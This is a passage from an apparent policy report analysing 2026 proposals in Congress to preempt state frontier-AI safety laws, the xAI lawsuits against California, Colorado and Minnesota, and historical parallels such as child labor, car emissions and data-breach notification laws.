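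On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, House Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published the outline of a law that followed this approach. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside checks and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said that it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The White House had opposed Utah's attempt to do that about nine months earlier.

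Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her update also moved toward letting states keep stricter laws.

The table compares the effect of three of the 2026 proposals on state rules. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the bill of July.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
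| Safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Allowed |
| Yearly independent audits in Illinois | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Allowed |
| Summaries of training data in California | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A cap on AI improving itself, if California adopts one | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Rules for employers that use AI to screen job applicants | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

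### Who wants an override, and why

The White House says American leadership in AI requires a single national rule, but its own safety measures for frontier models have been mostly voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to share new models with the government before release. If Congress had overridden the state laws and left safety policy to the administration, developers would have had few binding duties on catastrophic risk.

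AI companies disagree about how Washington should treat state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, and offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal testing. That June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* against the ten-year moratorium and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Some industry groups also opposed the June 2026 draft, even though it included a temporary override.

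Companies have a stronger case for overriding state laws on audits than on safety frameworks, because states with different rules about who may act as an auditor could make a developer pay for two audits of the same model. A single federal system for licensing auditors would prevent that.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, as did forty attorneys general from both parties. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it. Republicans who defend state AI laws share their party's usual suspicion of federal power, and many want to protect children from chatbots or artists from imitation. Both causes are popular in conservative states, which helps explain why the White House's later plans exempted child safety laws.

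Safety groups want a national rule, but they differ over what they would give up for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a narrow override of state laws if Congress also passes a strong federal framework. Under its proposal, the government would check developers' models itself until a market of independent auditors exists. The September letter, which the same group signed, asked for a federal floor. The two positions are consistent if the group prefers a floor but would settle for a narrow ceiling. Critics of such a deal can point out that federal rules may weaken after an election, and that a state that had lost its own law could not make up for it.

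Unions opposed the moratorium, which would have covered automated decision systems and so could have stopped states from regulating how employers use software to hire, monitor and dismiss workers. They also opposed the June draft, although it was much friendlier to them. It would have preserved state labor laws and required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

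### What the midterm elections change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed by then. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote.

This makes another bare moratorium very unlikely. Republicans will lose control of the reconciliation procedure that gave them their best chance in 2025, and an override would need the support of Democratic leaders. But Democrats cannot pass a federal floor alone, because the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and Trump could veto it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

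If the two parties cannot agree, the state laws stay in force, though the administration can keep suing the states. Companies that want relief from the state laws need Congress to pass a new law, and may have to accept stricter federal duties in return. Safety advocates can wait for federal rules on frameworks and incident reports, because three states already require them. They have more reason to compromise if they want something the states have not provided, such as emergency power to stop a dangerous model.

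### How the roles have changed since 1916

AI companies have sought federal action, while unions and many reformers have defended the states. The sides were reversed in the child labor fight, when reformers asked Congress to act and manufacturers defended state authority.

Both sides' arguments depend on which states have the most influence on the market. With child labor, the laxest states put pressure on the others, while with AI the strictest states have the most influence because their laws apply to products sold there, wherever they were developed. In each case, people who disliked the result asked Congress to change it. Constitutional principle mattered more to some than to others. Edgar Gardner Murphy left the National Child Labor Committee over its support for a federal law, and some Republicans today oppose an override that their own president wants.

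The reversal also changes who benefits from delay in Congress. Employers could carry on as before while child labor bills stalled, but AI developers remain subject to California's law if Congress fails to pass its own.

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act have more in common with the cotton industry's code of 1933 than with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Mill owners accepted a federal minimum age of sixteen as part of a bargain that also limited their competitors' machine hours. The two AI bills similarly offered developers relief from state duties in return for federal ones. The mill owners, however, did not ask Congress to abolish stricter state age limits. Those limits applied only to mills inside the state, so owners elsewhere had no reason to care about them.

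The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to the 1938 law, which let states keep any higher standard for child labor. The legal design is nearly the same, but the political support is different. In 1938, manufacturers in strict states stood to gain from a federal floor because it raised their competitors' costs. An AI developer would gain little in this way, since its main competitors already sell in the same three states and must follow the same laws. A floor would also leave it with several sets of rules to follow. The sponsors will therefore have to rely more on voters, safety groups and unions than the New Dealers did. They will also need the signature of a president who has spent two years seeking an override, whereas Roosevelt supported the 1938 act from the start.

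A federal floor for AI would also be harder to write than one for child labor. A minimum working age of eighteen is clearly stricter than one of sixteen, but it is less clear whether Illinois's independent auditors are stricter than federally licensed ones or just different. If Congress protects only "stronger" state laws, judges will have to decide which laws qualify. If it protects every additional state requirement, developers could face several audits and would have good reason to go back to Congress for a ceiling.

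## Court challenges to state AI laws, 2025–2026

Employers won their biggest court victories over child labor against federal laws. The Supreme Court struck down the federal child labor laws of 1916 and 1919, but it had upheld an Illinois child labor law in 1913. Since *United States v. Darby* (1941), few lawyers doubt that Congress may regulate trade in AI models, and AI companies sue the states instead.

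xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, brought all three of the main cases, in California, Colorado and Minnesota. The Justice Department joined one of them and filed a statement in another. None had produced a final ruling by early December 2026, and none concerns a frontier-AI law. Nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53, which has been in force since January, or New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

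### Burdens on interstate trade

A company could challenge SB 53 under the dormant Commerce Clause, the rule that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for an industry group, argues that a state AI law could fail because it favors the state's own businesses, regulates conduct in other states, or burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state.

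The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that their boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California, and a new packing plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court weighed that cost against Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation, called that interest tenuous, and ruled for the grower.

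In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the burden was much larger. Producers said California's rules on pig stalls would raise the cost of each pig by more than $13, or 9.2 percent, and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. They still lost, 5–4. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade, because they could change all their barns, keep separate pigs for California or stop selling there.

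The Arnold & Porter lawyers treat that second view as the opinion of the Court, but only four justices held it. Barrett thought the burden was substantial, and so did the four dissenters, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson. The precedent is therefore slightly better for industry than its lawyers said. A challenger would still have trouble finding five votes among the justices who decided the pork case. If Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett refused to weigh economic costs against lives, the challenger would need all four dissenters and either Sotomayor or Kagan, who both ruled against the pork producers.

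Suppose a Texas developer that sells access to its model in every state sues over SB 53, the California law that requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report most serious incidents within 15 days. A judge would first consider whether the act discriminates against out-of-state companies, and the developer would lose on that point. The act sets the same thresholds for companies everywhere, and much of the cost falls on Californians because several of the largest developers are based in the state.

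The developer could then argue that California is regulating what happens in Texas. Lower courts used to read the Supreme Court's older cases as forbidding a state to regulate transactions that took place entirely outside it. The pork decision narrowed that prohibition mainly to laws that tie prices inside a state to prices outside it, and SB 53 does not regulate prices. But the Court left open whether a state may directly regulate conduct in another state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota from controlling the price of drugs that manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state.

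Lawyers at Arnold & Porter accept that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. The Texas developer sells to Californians, and the disasters that the act covers could harm them directly. The developer's case would be stronger if it kept a model in Texas for its own staff and California demanded a report on the risks. California could then justify the demand only by the danger to people in the state. The lawyers say it is too early to tell how courts will treat such cases.

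SB 53 would very probably survive the remaining challenge, under the *Pike* test. If the developer spends $1 billion a year on its models and $5 million on writing, updating and following the paperwork, the act raises its costs by half of one percent. A burden proportional to the one in the pork case would be $92 million. California would answer that publishing safety plans makes companies follow them, which lowers the risk of an incident that kills dozens of people. The state would not have to prove how many lives the act saves, because the developer has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

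According to the memo, the laws most exposed after the pork decision include those that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state's market and those that force it to use a single production method everywhere. A developer that releases a model for free download is in the first situation, because it can't keep Californians from using the model and has no price to raise to cover its costs. But the lawyers admit that a court might treat free release as just one way of doing business, which the rule does not protect.

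The second description fits the objection that nobody can afford to train a model to two standards. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so it imposes no single method. The stricter measures that California published in November would be much easier to challenge. A cap on using AI to improve AI could change how a company does all its research and might cost billions of dollars.

The rule applies only where Congress has not acted, so Congress can permit state laws that the rule would otherwise forbid, as long as it does so clearly. Congress eventually did this for dry states, letting them keep out liquor from other states. A federal law that set minimum requirements and expressly let states require more, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, could protect state laws from this kind of lawsuit as well as from preemption.

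### Compelled speech and the California case

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company that must publish a safety framework can therefore argue in court that the state is forcing it to speak, and its chances of winning depend on which test the judge applies.

Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it, which it can seldom do. Judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny to advertising and other commercial speech. The state then needs a substantial interest and a rule that restricts or compels no more speech than necessary. Judges apply a more lenient test when the state only requires plain facts about a product, as on a food label. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

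*xAI v. Bonta* may settle which of these tests applies to AI disclosures. The case concerns AB 2013, a California law of 2024 that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Developers must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

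xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI reasoned that a rival who learned even part of its list of sources would know what data to collect.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that the state had a substantial interest in helping consumers judge AI systems. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that he rejected the trade-secrets claim because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms and had not identified any particular dataset or process that the summary would reveal. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had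 understood the law well enough to challenge it.

Bernal decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. The wiki's description of the decision as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law is therefore too strong.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and asked it to apply strict scrutiny. California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, asked for an even more lenient test than Bernal's. It argued, in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency laws giving the public accurate information about commercial products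 deserve relaxed review.

The appeals court heard the case on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force.

A ruling for California on AB 2013 would help the state defend SB 53, but it would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional. The state defends AB 2013 as information for customers choosing between products. SB 53's safety frameworks are addressed mainly to regulators and the public, so they fit the category of commercial speech less neatly. SB 53 also requires companies to give judgments, not only facts. A developer can state as a fact that it tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, but it has to form an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

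In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a California rule that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny because it found that the rule forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. This reasoning gives opponents of SB 53 a stronger argument than anything in the dormant Commerce Clause cases. California could reply that preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as a state can have, and that SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains.

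Incident reports are easier to defend in court because companies send them to officials and need not publish them. In New York, they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The exemption protects trade secrets, but it also means the public may never learn of a near miss.

A broad enough First Amendment ruling for xAI could stop both Congress and the states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. If a state law fails under the dormant Commerce Clause, Congress can enact the same rule, but the First Amendment binds both levels of government. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, warned that companies could reuse xAI's arguments against future federal transparency requirements. *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, by contrast, left the states free to regulate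 child labor when Congress could not.

### The Justice Department in Colorado

On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced the task force that President Trump had ordered, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The department first acted against a state AI law in April, when it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's act, the only one that Trump had named in the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not respond when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work.

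xAI sued Colorado on April 9, about twelve weeks before the state's act on algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists a Commerce Clause claim among the company's arguments, alongside free speech, vagueness and equal protection. It is the only one of xAI's three suits that raises the argument about interstate trade.

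When the Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, it relied on equal protection instead. In its announcement, the department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity.

For example, an employer's AI tool might recommend 30 of every 100 male applicants for a job and 20 of every 100 female applicants. Under the department's theory, an employer afraid of liability would adjust the tool to bring the two rates closer, and would therefore be treating applicants differently because of their sex. One reply is that an employer can often fix a biased tool without favoring anyone, for instance by removing a question unrelated to the job.

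The equal protection argument had a practical advantage because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. Judge Daniel Domenico cited that right when he let the Justice Department join the case on the day it asked. But the argument would not work against the frontier-AI laws, which have no provisions about race or sex.

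Colorado agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend the case while the legislature reconsidered the act, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27. According to the docket in Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not act on any violation that happens before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing rules to carry out the law. The agreement also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

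Colorado passed a replacement law on May 14, with a start date of January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). If the state adopts them on January 15, 2027, xAI has until February 12 to ask for an injunction. If the judge then rules on June 1, companies cannot face penalties for anything they do before June 16, even though the law will formally have been in effect for more than five months.

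The case was still open in mid-November, and the only docket activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI has obtained a long pause for every company the law covers, although no judge has considered any of the company's constitutional arguments.

### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's May 2026 law bans tools that let users generate realistic nude images of identifiable people. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI says the law makes them liable even if they did not know what a user had made. The bill passed the state senate unanimously and the house with one opposing vote.

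xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it restricted far more speech than it needed to. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on July 31. He wrote that a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate". On September 4 he refused a longer-lasting injunction, mainly for the same reason, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim.

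The Justice Department played a smaller part in Minnesota than in Colorado. On August 18 it filed a statement that took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Its lawyers argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six neighboring states, blocked the law while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the court will decide the case. It still matters to other states because it shows that a court can suspend a law even when the law has near-unanimous support and a sympathetic subject.

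A ban on making certain images raises different First Amendment questions than a duty to publish a safety plan, so the Minnesota case will be more relevant to laws on what a model may produce than to SB 53.

### Limits on Washington

The administration has gone to court because a president can't cancel state laws by order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework because of Trump's December 2025 order would have no defense.

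The order's threat to withhold broadband money faces different limits. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but the conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, and leave states a real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it barred Congress from threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget.

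Broadband money is closer to the highway money in size. The $42 billion program averages about $840 million per state, spread over several years, and the order threatened only part of it. A state would therefore struggle to show coercion. It would do better to argue that Congress never authorized the condition. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump on that ground in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. A state could also argue that a developer's safety plan has little to do with building broadband networks.

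Even Congress cannot simply tell state legislatures what to do. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Justice Alito wrote that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass a law or forbid them to pass one.

The decision did not change ordinary preemption. Alito explained that a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's powers and must, in substance, regulate private parties. His example was the Airline Deregulation Act. Its text bars states from regulating fares and routes, but its effect is to give airlines a federal right to set their own.

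The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 falls between the betting law and the airline act. Like the betting law, it would have forbidden states to regulate without adding any federal rules. But it would also have freed companies from state regulation, as the airline act did, whereas the betting law gave private parties no rights. Fu and Phillips-Robins think such a ban needs to come with federal regulation of private conduct, and Farlow disagrees.

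Farlow has the somewhat better argument, since Alito looked at what a law does for private parties rather than how Congress phrased it. But the airlines' freedom was part of a system of federal rules, and the moratorium would have put developers under no comparable system. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a moratorium as a right that belongs to developers. The same question applies to the part of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, that would shield smaller developers from state rules without giving them federal duties.

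*Murphy* relies on the Tenth Amendment, as Justice Day did in *Hammer*, but it restricts Congress much less. Congress can still override any state AI law as long as it regulates the developers directly.

### The litigants and their timing

The cotton manufacturers sued through a mill worker, while xAI is suing in its own name. It may have no better option, because nobody outside the industry has much to lose from a published data summary, and a frontier-AI law doesn't put anyone in the position of a boy who loses his job under a child labor law.

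Clark's committee could also choose a district with a sympathetic judge. A company suing a state's attorney general has less choice because it normally has to sue in that state. xAI lost before the first judges to rule in California and Minnesota, and won its injunction only on appeal.

The Justice Department defended the federal child labor law in 1918, but in Colorado it sued alongside the company challenging the state's AI law.

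Both sets of challengers left their lawsuits late.

| Law | Signed | Lawsuit filed | Due to take effect | First ruling on an injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keating-Owen Act | September 1916 | August 1917 | September 1, 1917 | Granted August 31, 1917 |
| California training data law | September 2024 | December 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Refused March 4, 2026 |
| Colorado algorithmic discrimination act | May 2024 | April 9, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | None |
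| Minnesota nudification ban | May 2026 | July 27, 2026 | August 1, 2026 | Refused September 4, 2026 |

xAI lost the first two rounds of its Minnesota court challenge because it waited, although waiting had not hurt the mill owners. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law has real problems, but its headline is about the company's delay.

The largest difference from the child labor cases is how many companies joined the challenge. Clark's committee represented an organized industry, at least in the South. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training data summaries and did not sue, and xAI published its own while its lawsuit was pending. The leading developers have even less reason to fight SB 53, because they were already publishing safety frameworks before it passed.

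That could change with a stricter law. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will cost companies more than publishing a plan, and a legal limit on AI research would cost them even more. New York will be the next test of whether anyone objects to the present model. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027. If a company intends to challenge the RAISE Act and times its lawsuit as xAI has, it will probably file in the last days of December.

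## How far one history can predict another

Connecticut passed the first state law on factory children in 1813, but the United States didn't get a lasting national child labor law until 1938. AI safety laws might follow the same course, with uneven state laws, failed attempts in Congress and finally a national minimum standard. The child labor case shows that such a course is possible and how one step led to the next, but a single case can't show how common it is.

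### What one case can support

The lesson of child labor law depends on when the history ends. In 1920 Congress was taxing employers of children after losing once in the Supreme Court, and an observer could have concluded that it would always find another way to restrict child labor. By 1930 the Court had struck down the tax and the child labor amendment had stalled, so the same observer might have concluded that the issue would always be left to the states.

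Child labor is also famous partly because Congress eventually passed a national law. Suppose states regulate 100 subjects and Congress later passes national laws on 20 of them. If historians write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, then 10 of the 14 histories will end in a national law. A reader judging from these histories would put the chance of a national law at about 70 percent, when it is really 20 percent.

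Such a reader might miss the history of data-breach notification laws. Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* dates the first state law requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data to 2002, in California, and the last to 2018, in Alabama. Congress has never passed a general breach-notification law.

Writers can also pick the history that suits their conclusion. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses steamboats to argue for central oversight by experts, and Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 to warn against regulating too hard and too early. That act required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every steam-driven road vehicle and set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. The note repeats the common view that Britain lost its lead in making cars because of the law, but doesn't try to prove it. A supporter of California's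 first AI safety bill could cite the steamboats and an opponent could cite the Locomotive Act, but neither citation would show which of the two AI resembles.

A better method is to choose a historical comparison for its similar causes, before looking at the outcome. Child labor and frontier AI look alike on the surface, because in both cases states acted first, Congress argued and businesses sued. But competition from laxer states, which drove child labor reformers to Congress in 1906, hardly affects AI developers who sell in every state.

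Federal rules on factory pollution and child labor both drew support from states worried about competition. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older industrial states supported federal air pollution standards because the standards set minimum requirements for their less developed rivals. In 1916, a Rhode Island congressman gave the same reason for supporting a federal child labor law.

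The Clean Air Act offers a rough test of whether this cause matters, because it covers both factories and cars. It lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones on factory smoke but, with an exception for California, stops them from writing their own standards for new cars. A factory pollutes where it stands and can move to a laxer state. Carmakers sell the same models everywhere and do not want to build a different version for each state. The cotton mills resembled the factories, while frontier developers resemble the carmakers. Carmakers were also few, rich and well organized, which may have helped them win a federal ceiling, but frontier developers are too.

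### Five other histories

| Subject | First state laws | National law | Floor or ceiling | Who asked for a national law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labor | 1813 | 1916 and 1919, both struck down; 1938 | Floor | Reformers, unions and some employers in strict states |
| Food and drugs | Colonial rules on bread and meat; about half the states had laws by 1906 | 1906 | Mostly a floor | Food companies, farmers, chemists and women's clubs |
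| Nuclear power | After 1954 | 1946; private plants allowed from 1954 | Ceiling on radiation safety | Congress acted mainly out of concern about military uses |
| Car emissions | 1961 | 1965; override of state standards in 1967 | Ceiling, except for California | Carmakers and the federal health department |
| Unsolicited email | 1997 | 2003 | Ceiling, except for laws against deception | Email marketers |
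| Data-breach notices | 2002 | None | Neither | State attorneys general asked for a floor in 2005 |

**Car emissions law** is a better guide than child labor law to the kind of national AI law Congress might pass. The *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), from the state air regulator CARB, dates the first required emission control device to 1961 and the first tailpipe limits to 1966. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the start of California's regulation to 1957, but the timeline lists no requirement on carmakers that early.

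In 1965 a federal health official told senators that if you were a carmaker, you would "go out of your mind" trying to design engines for several different state standards. Two years later the carmakers asked for a single national standard, and the health department asked Congress to explicitly override state standards. California's delegation won an exception for the state, so the industry had two standards. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly.

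If Congress treated AI the same way, New York and Illinois could copy California's SB 53 but could not add to it. Illinois would lose its yearly audits unless California adopted them too.

California would have a weaker claim to an exception for AI than it had for cars. Congress accepted that the state's smog was unusually bad, but an AI system that helped someone build a weapon could harm people in any state. California would have to rely on the other reason Congress gave in 1967, that the state had regulated first and could test ideas for the rest of the country.

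Such an exception can also be fragile. California needs a federal waiver for each new set of car standards, and Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports that President Trump signed resolutions canceling several recent waivers on June 12, 2025. Eleven states sued the same day. A year later, the Environmental Protection Agency sent Congress four more waivers that Congress could cancel, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

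**Data-breach notification** laws are the closest match to frontier AI on whether states undercut each other. A company's duty to notify depends mainly on where the affected people live, so the company can't escape that duty by moving its offices. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that 22 states passed notification laws in 2005, after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint affected 163,000 people. Forty-seven states had such laws by 2015. Alabama, which had once repealed a child labor law to attract a cotton mill, was the last state to pass a notification law, but an Alabama company gained little from the delay if it had customers elsewhere.

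The states do not all have the same rule. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) finds that 20 states set deadlines of 30 to 60 days, while the others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". Companies have operated under these differences for two decades. In 2005, 44 attorneys general asked for a national law that would leave state laws in force, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Healey Calls on Congress to Preserve States' Authority*). In 2015 that office opposed a federal bill that it thought would weaken protection in Massachusetts.

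But breach laws spread under easier conditions than frontier-AI laws are likely to face. Breaches are common, and the laws apply to all kinds of businesses, so no single industry had as much reason to fight them as AI developers have to fight a strict safety law.

Unsolicited email, one part of internet law, shows how a strict state law can provoke a weaker federal one. By 2003 more than half the states had laws on commercial email, most of them aimed at deception. California then passed a law that would have required marketers to get people's consent before emailing them. According to *CAN SPAM Act* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004), this drove the industry to lobby for a less restrictive federal law. President George W. Bush signed one on December 16, 2003. It let marketers email people until they objected, and it took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's law was due to start.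 If California adopts its proposed cap on AI systems improving themselves, developers will have a similar reason to lobby Congress.

**Nuclear power** is most like AI on the question of expertise. Before 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology, so Congress did not have to displace established state laws. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, explains that federal law now controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a plant and what it may cost. This gives states more power than it seems to. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state's concern was economic. A state that lost its power over the safety of AI models could similarly use its control over land and electricity to block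 data centers.

**Food and drugs** come closest to child labor in how long Congress took to act. A member introduced the first broad bill in 1879, and EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* counts some 160 bills by 1906. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* says that honest food companies wanted help against rivals who sold cheap fakes, such as strawberry jam made from apple scraps and timothy seeds. They also disliked the differences between state laws, and one jam maker complained that "we have to manufacture differently for each state". Businesses therefore both feared cheaper competitors and disliked conflicting rules, motives that mostly appear separately in the histories of child labor and AI.

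The 1906 act did not stop states from adding their own requirements. In *Savage v. Jones* (1912), the Supreme Court let Indiana require sellers of animal feed to disclose ingredients, though the federal act did not. But a year later, in *McDermott v. Wisconsin*, the Court stopped Wisconsin from making grocers remove labels that met the federal rules.

The big meatpackers opposed federal inspection until 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's packing plants and meat sales fell by half. They then accepted inspection as a way to win back customers, as long as taxpayers paid for it. AI developers might accept regulation for similar reasons after a serious accident.

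### What the Carnegie study found

In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for patterns across cases like these, as well as aviation, medical devices and food labels. They found three main purposes behind federal overrides of state laws on new technologies.

Congress most often wanted to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry. Food manufacturers asked it for a national nutrition label in the late 1980s because many states were considering their own. State officials feared that a federal rule would be weak and poorly enforced, so Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The draft AI bill of June 2026 offered state attorneys general a similar role.

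Congress has also held back a single state. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and in 2016, less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker national rule that overrode it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think such an override makes sense only if the state's rule is both unusual and flawed and could become the national standard in practice. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk, and about half the states were considering labels of their own.

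The third purpose was to use federal expertise, as with drugs and nuclear reactors. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single expert regulator can also slow an industry, so AI companies that want an override may not get lighter regulation.

The finding that Congress seldom overrides state law without supplying a federal rule is the strongest historical evidence against a bare moratorium on state AI laws. One exception is the 1998 law that barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, which Congress kept extending until it made the ban permanent in 2016. But that ban applied to taxes and did not leave a safety risk unregulated.

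The study can help predict what form a federal AI law would take. It is a weaker guide to whether Congress will pass one, because its main cases, which do not include data-breach notification, are ones in which Congress acted.

In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins saw conflicting state rules on AI development as a plausible threat that had not yet arrived. They said the best time for a federal compromise was after state laws began to conflict but before they became entrenched. By December 2026, with three similar frontier-AI laws and one audit requirement, the country was close to that point.

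California's proposed cap could make it an outlier like Vermont, but Congress would find it harder to dismiss the cap as baseless because AI developers themselves publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Food labeling law is also a better guide than child labor law to how lawsuits over AI disclosure might end, because food labeling and AI disclosure laws both make companies publish information. Food companies sued Vermont partly on First Amendment grounds, and in 2015 a federal judge refused to block the labels. Congress overrode the law while the companies' appeal was pending, so the appeals court never ruled. If a developer sued over SB 53, Congress might likewise override the law before the courts had finished.

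### The objection that AI is not like a factory good

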